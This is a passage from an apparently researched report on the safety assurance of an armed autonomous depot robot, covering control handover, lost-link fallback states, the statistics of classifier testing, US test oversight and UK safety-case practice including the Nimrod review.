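A machine is also vulnerable when one operator hands it to another. If both think the other is in charge, nobody is watching the robot. If both send commands, it may receive contradictory orders. Under OSP-12, one operator should keep active control throughout. The Department of Defense describes a sequence that would work like this at the depot:

1. The night operator keeps control and sends the morning operator everything needed to run the robot, including its position, the state of the gun and the day's repairs.
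2. The morning operator confirms that all of it has arrived.
3. The night operator sends a message telling the morning operator to take control.

The handover procedure should be deterministic, and both operators should train for it. The team would still have to settle what happens to decisions already in progress. If the night operator has authorised fire at an attacker, the morning operator may not know what the man looks like. Cancelling the authorisation at handover would be safer for repairmen, though it could leave a guard without support for several seconds.

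This sequence depends on a working control station. The guide's reasons for a handover include an imminent threat to the operator's position, but according to the notes, technical problems at the station may make a transfer impossible. Another operator may then have to take control without the first one's help. The depot would need a second console with its own access to the robot, and a way to block the first console in case it starts working again.

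### When the link or a part fails

Sometimes no operator can reach the robot. Under DSP-11, the system should then go to a preconfigured safe state and mode, so people have to choose its response before the mission. The precept covers any safety-significant failure, such as a lost link or a broken part. Under PSP-8, the system should also try to re-establish a lost link.

The robot first has to determine that the link has failed, and the notes to DSP-7 recommend a fixed time limit for this. With a limit of 2 seconds, a robot moving at 5 m/s travels 10 metres out of contact before it reacts, and with a limit of 10 seconds it travels 50 metres. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, it might stop every time it passed behind a metal shed. DSP-11's notes also distinguish planned losses of contact from unexpected ones. If the robot always loses contact for eight seconds behind the fuel store, the team could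 allow a longer silence there than along the rest of the fence.

Regaining contact can be dangerous too. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, a drone receives a command to fire just before it loses contact. When contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to the planned or expected state. At the depot, a trigger message might get held up in the radio system and arrive 40 seconds late, when a guard is standing where the attacker was. The notes therefore recommend considering a limit on how long an undelivered message stays valid.

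Some broken parts are hard for the machine to detect. The Department warns about this problem with add-on control kits. If the depot robot were an ordinary tractor fitted with such a kit, the kit might not register a grinding noise that would have made a driver stop. No preconfigured response will help if the system doesn't detect the failure.

### Stopping in the air, on land and at sea

A response that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. In one of the guide's examples, the steering cable on an unmanned sea-craft snapped. The craft detected the failure and went to its preset safe state, then spun in circles until its fuel ran out. The system followed its design, so the fault was in the choice of safe state.

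The Department of Defense suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. This would remove the danger of a collision under power but leave the craft adrift. In a current of 2 knots, it would drift a nautical mile in half an hour, perhaps into a shipping lane.

| Failure | Simple response | What could go wrong | A response planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft loses its link | Keep flying | It flies out of range | Return to a known point and try to reconnect |
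| Aircraft loses its engine | Glide straight ahead | It comes down on a road | Glide to a chosen recovery point |
| Ground vehicle loses its link | Cut the motor | It rolls downhill or blocks a gate | Apply the brakes, or drive slowly to a preset point |
| Boat loses its steering | Keep the engine running | It circles near other vessels | Stop the engine, warn nearby ships and anchor if possible |

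A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers need to give it a route and enough fuel to follow it. Under OSP-7, the operator should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. An aircraft with nobody aboard can also crash deliberately in an empty area. That fits PSP-7, under which programmes should put people's safety ahead of saving the machine.

The depot robot can usually stop, and its designers can use brakes that a spring closes and electric power holds open, so that they lock if the power fails. But stopping isn't always the best choice. A robot that stops in the main gate could delay an ambulance, and an intruder could seize one that stops beside a hole in the fence.

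In another of the guide's examples, a ground vehicle that has lost its command signal drives itself at reduced speed to a preset exit point. The depot robot could likewise retreat to its shed, but only if it could still detect people in its path. If its rangefinder had also failed, it would have to stop where it was. The team might therefore want several safe states and a rule for choosing between them. Each additional state makes the rule harder to verify, so a short list would be better than a separate response for each position along the fence.

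The gun needs its own response, because stopping the tracks does not make a live gun safe. The earlier rules on confirmed targets and expiry times determine what the robot may still engage after losing its link.

### Two meanings of "safe state"

The guide's section on states and modes defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk for its current mode and environment, while the glossary defines it as one in which the system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities".

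An armed robot on patrol can meet only the first definition. A loaded gun with its power on can harm people by design. Unloading the gun removes that danger, but a half-tonne machine can still roll onto someone's foot or block an escape route. A strict reading of the glossary definition would exclude almost any heavy vehicle.

The choice of definition affects several precepts. Under OSP-2, people treat the system as unsafe until someone has verified a safe state. With the glossary definition, the depot robot would be unsafe for its entire patrol, and an abort under DSP-8 might have no safe state to reach. With the first definition, the abort could end with the robot stopped, its brakes on and its gun unpowered, which engineers can build.

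The first definition also lets a programme call almost any state safe by accepting its risk. To prevent this, the engineers should record which mode and surroundings they assumed, which hazards remain and who accepted them. The glossary definition is still a useful target for maintenance, because a mechanic about to put his hand inside the robot wants to know that it can't hurt him, even if somebody has accepted the risk that it might.

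Maritime regulators also define safety by the level of risk. Under the IMO code, a ship's fallback state should not result in "an intolerable risk". A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes a "Minimum Risk Condition" as a "safe(r) state". "Safer" is more accurate than "safe" because a ship without propulsion in a storm may have only bad options.

### Rules that shape the fallback

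Rules for each domain narrow the choice. The Department of Defense describes design standards for aviation systems as mandatory, and its references for PSP-2 include MIL-HDBK-516C, the military handbook of airworthiness certification criteria. A drone's designers must therefore satisfy airworthiness authorities as well as their own safety board.

At sea, the international collision regulations cover warships as well as merchant ships. Most vessels must keep out of the way of one that can't manoeuvre, which at night shows two red lights, one above the other. A drone boat that has lost its steering should be able to switch on those lights without an operator. Otherwise, an approaching crew may expect it to turn.

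Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), each ship has an "operational envelope" that describes its capabilities and limits. If the ship leaves that envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state that people have assessed and can test. Losing one system doesn't always require this, because the ship may still operate within its envelope. If the fallback state fails, contingency plans apply. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

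The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments don't yet have to apply it, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The present code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, so a navy could use its scheme for an armed drone boat but wouldn't have to.

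Engineers have less guidance for ground vehicles. The Department of Defense's references for PSP-2 cover airworthiness, fuzes, bomb racks, rocket motors and drone control systems, but include no standard specifically for unmanned ground vehicles. The list is open-ended, and a depot will have its own traffic and weapons rules, but the robot's engineers would still have to decide for themselves how long it may drive without a link, where it may stop, and who may approach it afterwards.

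## How much can testing show?

Suppose the depot's engineers want to show that the classifier mistakes fewer than one repairman in 1,000 for an armed intruder. They run 100 trials, sending people with tools to the fence, and the classifier labels every one correctly. The engineers have learned very little, because a classifier that gets one in 1,000 wrong would still make no errors in 100 trials about 90% of the time.

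### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of an error in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means that a classifier with an error rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the team needs about 3/p trials.

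For an error rate of one in 1,000, the exact figure is 2,995 trials without an error. The robot meets about 20 repairmen a year, so waiting for that many real encounters would take 150 years. The team could stage the encounters instead, which would take about 250 hours at five minutes each.

To show with the same confidence that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million hours, the team needs about 3 million hours of operation without one. That would take 375 years for one robot patrolling 8,000 hours a year, or seven and a half years for a fleet of 50. The software would have to stay unchanged throughout. Reliability growth models track how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood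 concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means an unacceptable system would get through the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

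If the classifier makes one error, the team has to include the probability of exactly one error in the sum:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this for one in 1,000 is 4,742. If the team stops at 2,995 trials with one error, it can claim only that the rate is below about one in 630. The team should also choose the length of the test beforehand. If it plans 2,995 trials but extends the test to 4,742 only after seeing an error, a classifier with an error rate of one in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

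Good classifiers can also fail this test. One that errs once in 3,000 trials is three times better than the team requires, but it would make at least one error in 63% of such tests. To have a 90% chance of finishing 2,995 trials without an error, a classifier would have to err only once in about 28,000.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If ten volunteers each walk to the fence 300 times on one dull afternoon, the team has 3,000 trials but only ten people and one kind of light. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous trial failed. Suppose nine out of ten errors at the fence are immediately followed by another, perhaps because the same man is still standing in the same shadow. Errors then come in runs of ten on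 average, and even a poor classifier looks perfect during the long stretches between them. In a model of this kind, the team would need about 29,900 error-free trials, ten times as many as before.

The formula also assumes that test conditions match those in service. Suppose the classifier mislabels one repairman in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk. If only 1% of the trials take place at dusk, the average error rate is about one in 5,000, and the classifier will probably pass. If the maintenance office then moves half of all repairs to dusk, the error rate rises to about one in 200.

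A random test estimates how often ordinary visitors cause errors. It doesn't estimate how often an intruder who adapts to the robot will succeed. A disguise that reliably fools the classifier might appear in only one of 1,000 random encounters, but an intruder who wears it will fool the classifier every time. The team therefore needs a separate test in which people try to deceive the robot, and should report that result separately.

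### Retraining

The count also starts again when the software changes. An engineer who corrects a line of ordinary code can often work out which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining a neural network to recognise wrenches at dusk may change nearly all of its weights, and the network may start to mislabel men carrying ladders at noon. The Department of Defense notes in its current rules for operational testing that even training twice on the same pictures can produce two different networks.

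*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers the same problem for self-driving cars. It calls for some road testing of each version, because a new version can be worse than the old one even when reliability growth models show an upward overall trend.

Rerunning the old test is worthwhile because it reveals new errors on familiar pictures, but a pass becomes less convincing each time the team uses the test to choose between versions. Suppose the engineers retrain the classifier 20 times and every version mislabels, on average, one person in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes, and the team might then present it as the one that worked.

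The depot team can limit retesting by retraining rarely, keeping a fresh set of trials for the final version, and partitioning the software so that the braking monitor doesn't need retesting.

### What the team knew beforehand

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before road testing begins, such as years of records from the same classifier at another depot or strong results from an earlier version. In Bayesian inference, they use this evidence to state how strongly they believe in each possible error rate, then update those beliefs as test results arrive.

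They seldom know enough to state a belief about every rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a conservative method that needs only a partial statement and then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with it. Suppose the team is confident to degree θ that the error rate is no higher than ε, a stricter figure than the rate p it wants to claim. After n trials without an error, its confidence in the claim is at least

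θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With ε at one in 10,000 and p at one in 1,000, the team needs this many trials to reach 95%:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 | Trials without an error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, although a team with weak evidence needs more trials here than under the rule of three. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of 95% mean different things. If the team's earlier belief concerns only the one-in-1,000 rate itself, the trials add nothing in the worst case, because the least favourable beliefs put the error rate either exactly at one in 1,000 or barely above it, and no realistic test can tell those apart.

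The figure in the left-hand column is the weak point. Raising it from 80% to 90% saves 901 trials, which gives a team short of time an incentive to be more confident. A reviewer should ask which records support the figure and whether the earlier classifier used the same camera.

### Scenes and proofs

A few well-chosen trials can find errors that thousands of similar ones miss. If the team lists four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four distances, four postures, five types of clothing and six objects a person might carry, there are 9,600 combinations. In combinatorial testing, engineers choose scenes so that every pair of values appears together at least once, which takes at least 30 scenes here and usually not many more. Covering every group of three values takes at least 150.

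Those 30 scenes would include a wrench at dusk, but perhaps not a wrench at dusk in the rain. They also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the team chose them for variety, not for how often they occur. A sensible programme would use them to find faults and a separate random sample to estimate the rate. Pairing won't add a condition that nobody listed, such as snow on the camera lens.

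Formal verification is a way to prove mathematically that a design has some property for every permitted input. For example, engineers could prove that the logic controlling the gun's power never switches it on unless the operator has turned the key. No test could cover every case. For a neural network, they can sometimes prove that a label stays the same however much each pixel varies within a small limit, which would rule out some errors caused by camera noise. But the difference between an image taken at noon and one taken at dusk is far larger than such limits. The proof also doesn't show that the label is correct, so it would still hold for a picture of a wrench that the network consistently labels a rifle.

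### Checking the simulator

A simulator can run a million encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a repairman caught between a guard and an armed attacker. The team can repeat each scene exactly except for the light and see whether the label changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that testing the complete system may be feasible for some autonomous systems if the simulation is realistic and engineers have high confidence in it.

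In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense says that models and simulations behind acquisition decisions must go through verification, validation and accreditation. The engineers would first verify that the simulator's code does what its designers specified. They would then validate the simulator by comparing its results with results from tests at the real depot fence. Finally, the intended user or another appropriate body would accredit it for a stated purpose, so accreditation for studying braking distances on wet grass wouldn't cover the recognition of rifles.

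A direct way to validate the simulator is to stage real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator, and compare the classifier's labels for each pair. Comparing only error rates can be misleading. The classifier might make five errors in 500 real encounters and five in the simulated copies, but mislabel men in the rain at the real fence and men with ladders in the simulator. The simulator would then be a poor guide to either problem.

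The rule of three then applies to the comparison. If the real and simulated labels agree in all 300 staged encounters, the team can be 95% confident that they disagree less than once in 100. Even if the team then runs a million simulated encounters without an error, it can't claim a real error rate much below one in 100 on this evidence alone, because the remaining errors might all occur where the simulator differs from the fence. To support a claim of one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 matched encounters, roughly as many as it would have needed without the simulator.

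Simulation is still good for finding faults, which the team can then confirm with a few real trials. It can also support strong claims about braking, where physics links results at one speed to results at another. It is weaker evidence for rates of misidentification, because a simulated jacket may lack the creases, glare and dirt that make a real classifier fail, and engineers don't know in advance which of those details matter.

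### Assuring a learned classifier

For a classifier, evidence should begin with the training pictures. The University of York published a method in 2021 called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, which run from defining the component's safety role through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. Each stage produces evidence for the safety argument. AMLAS groups the requirements for data under four headings, which the depot team might apply like this:

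| Requirement | Question about the pictures |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Do they show people at a fence, from the height of the robot's camera? |
| Completeness | Do they include every tool, season and type of light that the robot will meet? |
| Accuracy | Did the people who labelled them mark every wrench as a wrench? |
| Balance | Are there enough repairmen compared with soldiers and intruders? |

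The team also has to choose what to measure. Suppose 10,000 people come to the fence and ten are armed. A classifier that labels everyone "no threat" is 99.90% accurate but useless as a guard. A better classifier detects eight of the ten armed people and wrongly labels ten unarmed people as armed. It makes 12 errors, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.88%. Its recall, the share of armed people it detects, is 80%. Its precision, the share of its "armed" labels that are correct, is 44%.

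Both figures matter at the depot, since low recall endangers the guards and low precision endangers the repairmen. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS 2025). A classifier with better precision might lead to more wrongful shootings if its operators respond by checking fewer labels.

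A single average can also hide a higher error rate at dusk. To show a rate below one in 1,000 separately by day, at dusk and at night, in both dry and wet weather, the team needs 2,995 trials in each of the six conditions, or 17,970 in total. It could run fewer trials by showing the rate only in dry daylight and restricting the robot's use of labels to those conditions, but the robot must then detect when they no longer hold.

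Software that detects unfamiliar pictures needs its own test. Suppose the team shows it 200 scenes unlike anything in the training data, such as a man in a beekeeper's suit, and it marks 190 of them "unsure". The other ten get an ordinary label, and some of those labels will be wrong. The 95% success rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar scene the testers thought of, because they can't draw a random sample of things that have never happened at the fence.

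### US guidance for testers

US forces distinguish developmental testing, which helps engineers check and improve a design, from operational testing, which assesses whether troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out operational testing procedures specific to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires much of what the previous examples suggest.

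The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one, tune it with another, and share a third with the testers. Only the testers see the fourth, the independent test set, so developers cannot train towards it. This set must not contain any item from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. But two nearly identical frames, taken a tenth of a second apart in the same video, count as different items. The depot's testers should therefore separate pictures by day, place and person, although the manual does not explicitly require this.

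Evaluators must also test the model inside the complete system, including any effect of compressing it to run on the robot's hardware. If engineers retrain it, the test plan must identify which tests to repeat. Live-fire testing must include attempts to poison the data or deceive the model. Once the system is in service, the programme must watch for data drift, a change in what the system encounters. At the depot, a rise in "unsure" labels from 4% to 12% in November might be the first sign that the classifier has trouble with winter coats.

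The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and covers the depot's classifier well. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the Department plans to add when test procedures for them mature. A robot that learns to drive by trial and error, or takes instructions through a language model, is therefore at least partly outside its scope.

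The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The September guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and that opaque AI components leave performance unknown in untested scenarios. It recommends methods including adversarial testing, run-time assurance and extensive simulation. These can reduce the uncertainty, but none of them lets a tester avoid the 3 million hours.

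The September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. It would cover the classifier when it is part of the robot, but probably not when the same software runs in a watchtower and only labels people for an armed guard, who could make the same fatal mistake.

### Who checks the tests

The military services run most of their own operational tests. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees the tests of major weapons and reports independently on the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30, saying it had redundant and non-essential functions. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

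Accounts of the size of the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions before the cut, 106 of them filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, breaks the positions down by area. Its figures add up to 89 authorised positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Land warfare, the area most likely to cover an armed ground robot, went from 19 positions to four, then to five.

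The office's list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Breaking Defense, some programmes had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop.

GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to follow, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They had seen the effects first-hand, but they also had an interest in a larger office. Former officials told Defense One that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. The Army could still test the depot robot thoroughly, but if it left out dusk conditions, there would be fewer outsiders to point out the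 omission.

Many armed robots may never reach the office, because the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition offers a faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list. The office's staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this as a concern, not as something it had seen happen.

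In a December 2025 audit, GAO compared the Department's test policies with four practices of leading product developers: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices and that GAO made 13 recommendations. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees said that the Department had not addressed any of the 13. These members oppose the staff cuts, so their letter is not a neutral account.

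They also objected that the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026) covered the withdrawal on 31 August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without those reports, outside engineers have fewer ways to learn how similar systems performed, and a programme that uses earlier results as prior evidence may find them harder to defend in public.

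Another GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined how the Department carries out its responsible AI policy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, and that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Department had counted by February, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a classifier in service, the depot's operators won't learn that its repairmen now come at dusk until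 the robot mislabels one of them.

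## What is a safety case, and how well does the method work?

Tests would give the depot programme braking measurements, classifier error rates and operator response times. No single result shows that the robot is safe enough to patrol the fence. In Britain, defence engineers connect such results in a safety case, an argument that officials and outside reviewers can follow and challenge.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for contractors in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, known as Defence Standard 00-056. The current edition of the requirements is Part 1 Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for the robot at the depot would therefore not cover the same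 robot at an airport.

The standard applies when a contract invokes it, and the Ministry can tailor it for each project. In the 2023 edition, the Ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The Pentagon had made the opposite change in its 2021 precepts. The British standard is narrower than MIL-STD-882E because it covers only harm to people. If the depot robot shot its own camera mast, the standard would cover the damage only if it could lead to an injury.

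### A small example

A safety case begins with an overall claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe at this depot". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The context sets out where and when a claim applies. An assumption is a statement the engineers rely on without supporting it.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current version is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), in which claims are called goals and references to evidence are called solutions. A fragment for the robot's braking monitor might contain these elements:

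| Element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The robot stops before it hits a parked vehicle |
| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | The patrol track when dry, at up to 5 m/s |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about detection and braking |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The monitor detects every parked vehicle at least 7.5 metres away |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The robot stops within 7.5 metres once the monitor intervenes |
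| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | Mechanics keep the brakes in the condition in which the team tested them |
| Solution for G2 | Circle | Results of 300 detection trials |
| Solution for G3 | Circle | Results of the braking tests |

Arrows run from G1 through the strategy to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context and the assumption. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim can't support itself.

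A reviewer could find several faults in this fragment within minutes. The context excludes rain, so the argument does not cover wet weather, when wet grass could increase the stopping distance to 12.5 metres. G2 covers "every" parked vehicle, but 300 trials without a miss support only a miss rate below one in 100. Even if G2 and G3 are true, the robot could still hit a truck if the steering network can block the monitor's command to brake. The argument therefore needs another goal, that the monitor and the steering network are kept separate.

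The drawing makes these faults easier to find, but someone still has to find them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club cautions that GSN documents an argument but does not establish that it is true.

### How American practice differs

In programmes that follow MIL-STD-882E, engineers carry out the analyses that the contract requires and log each hazard with its risk, the measures against it and the official who accepted the remaining risk. A safety assessment report then summarises the hazards and risks before the system is tested or used. British contractors must keep a hazard log too, so the main difference is the overall argument they add to it.

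| | Tasks, log and report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | Which hazards are open, how serious each is, and who accepted it | Why the engineers think the whole system is safe, and under which conditions |
| Easy to miss | Remedies that conflict, or evidence that doesn't fit the conclusion | Weak evidence behind a persuasive argument |

For example, the depot's log might list the hazards to repairmen and guards as closed, even though the rule that blocks firing on old camera images could leave a guard undefended when the radio link is slow. An engineer who had to argue that the robot is safe as a whole would be more likely to notice this conflict, but only if the argument included a claim about how the safety measures interact.

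The American approach has the advantage that an auditor can check fairly quickly whether engineers did the required tasks. Judging a safety case takes more skill, since two good teams may structure the same argument differently. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, includes the criticism that a purely goal-based approach can lead developers to neglect good design principles. The reply there is that this depends on which rules accompany the safety case and whether the regulator can spot departures from good practice. Defence Standard 00-056 has such rules, including an order of precedence for remedies much like the one in MIL-STD-882E.

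Neither approach reveals a hazard that nobody thought of. In GSN, engineers can at least write "all credible hazards have been identified" as an assumption, which a reviewer can then question.

### Safety cases for autonomous systems

The safety case for an autonomous system has to show that the machine will detect when conditions have become unsuitable, whereas a conventional safety case usually assumes that a driver or pilot will notice.

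*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the overall claim in two. The system must be sufficiently safe inside the operating context its developers defined, and must remain so outside it. The developers first define that context and argue that the definition is adequate. They also analyse the system's decisions for hazards and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies what the system must and must not do to avoid those hazards.

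Many conventional safety cases have no close equivalent to the claim about operation outside the context. If the depot team had tested the robot only without snow, it would have to show that the robot can detect snow, stop relying on its classifier, and follow a strategy that keeps risk as low as possible. This part of the argument also covers periods when an operator drives the robot by hand, including handovers of control.

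SACE also requires arguments about confidence. The team must show that the design deals with each hazardous situation on its list, and must also argue that the list is complete enough. Small black squares on the diagram mark where such an argument is required.

The current edition of SACE is version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, which mainly revises the verification stage of the first issue, from July 2022. SACE covers one system at a time, before deployment, and leaves learned components to AMLAS, York's method for machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", though defining it could be the hardest part of the safety case for an armed robot.

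UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case. The ANSI standards store lists the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. This edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard applies to products that operate without human supervision, which UL says include mining and farm vehicles and lightweight drones.

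UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) mainly adds long prompt lists to a conventional safety case. These list topics for the team to address, which offers some protection against forgotten hazards. However, this first edition used light road vehicles as its example and didn't attempt extensive prompts for other applications. The depot team could find mud on a sensor in a list for cars, but probably not a gun's firing circuit. The robot also fits the standard only in part, because it steers without supervision but requests an operator's approval before it fires.

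### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of the method involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The government commissioned an inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, and published the result as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The safety case for RAF Nimrod XV230 took nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. The people who prepared it generally assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, the work became essentially a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into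 The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The Review blamed poor work and not the idea of a safety case, so its conclusion supports the method as much as it undermines it. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) nevertheless described faults that went beyond one aircraft and had produced what he called "paper safety". The military's safety cases had been too long and obscure, contractors had routinely written them without enough input from operators, and auditors had checked only the process.

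His Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the Review, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations but rejected this one. A new name would have reminded authors to look for danger, but it wouldn't have helped a team that already believed the aircraft was safe.

The depot programme could make the same mistake with a classifier that had worked for years in a watchtower, where a guard looked at each person before acting. The classifier's clean record there would be poor evidence about its safety on an armed robot.

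### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that the method encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and notice evidence for what one already believes. A team that has to show the robot's brakes work may test them on clean, level ground, while a team looking for ways the robot could hit a truck is more likely to try mud, worn tracks and a slope. Leveson therefore wants engineers to look for evidence that a system is unsafe.

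In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins treat this objection as credible. They reject others for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that writing the case late makes the bias worse. By then, the team can't easily change the design, so it is under pressure to show that the existing one is safe.

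Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Leveson developed STPA and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are among the developers of SACE. But the methods are compatible, and Defence Standard 00-056 allows contractors to use STPA to find hazards. The bias is not limited to safety cases either. An American engineer who must close every entry in a hazard log before a deadline has much the same motive to accept a convenient test result.

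### Recording doubts and watching the claims

One remedy is to make doubts part of the case. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt an argument a defeater. It can attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects the two. The 2021 version of GSN added a way to show such challenges in the diagram. For the braking example, the team might record these:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible response |
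|---|---|---|
| A robot failed to stop for a parked trailer last week | The claim that the monitor detects every vehicle | Find the cause and withdraw the claim until the team has fixed it |
| All 300 trials used the same green truck | The evidence | Repeat the trials with other vehicles |
| The steering network might block the brake command | The reasoning | Add a claim about separation and test it |

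The UK Ministry of Defence similarly requires contractors to do work capable of detecting "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, and to give access in their reports to any they find. The standard includes a note about autonomous systems, which may behave unexpectedly by design. Engineers must analyse unexpected behaviour to decide whether it is part of the design or a sign that the system is unsafe. For example, if the depot robot begins to take a wider line round one bend, that might be a sensible response to mud or the first sign that its position estimate is drifting.

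Recorded doubts help only if the team records the awkward ones. A team that wants approval could list 50 minor defeaters, answer them all, and leave out the doubt about whether the classifier works at dusk. This is a good reason to have an outsider add to the list.

Under the British standard, the Ministry can appoint an independent safety auditor, who may question whether the contractor's safety plan was adequate as well as whether the contractor followed it. But independence doesn't guarantee good work. The Review found that Nimrod's independent adviser had failed to carry out its role properly. The depot programme would need a reviewer with enough time and expertise to repeat some of the analysis, and with nothing to lose by reporting a fault.

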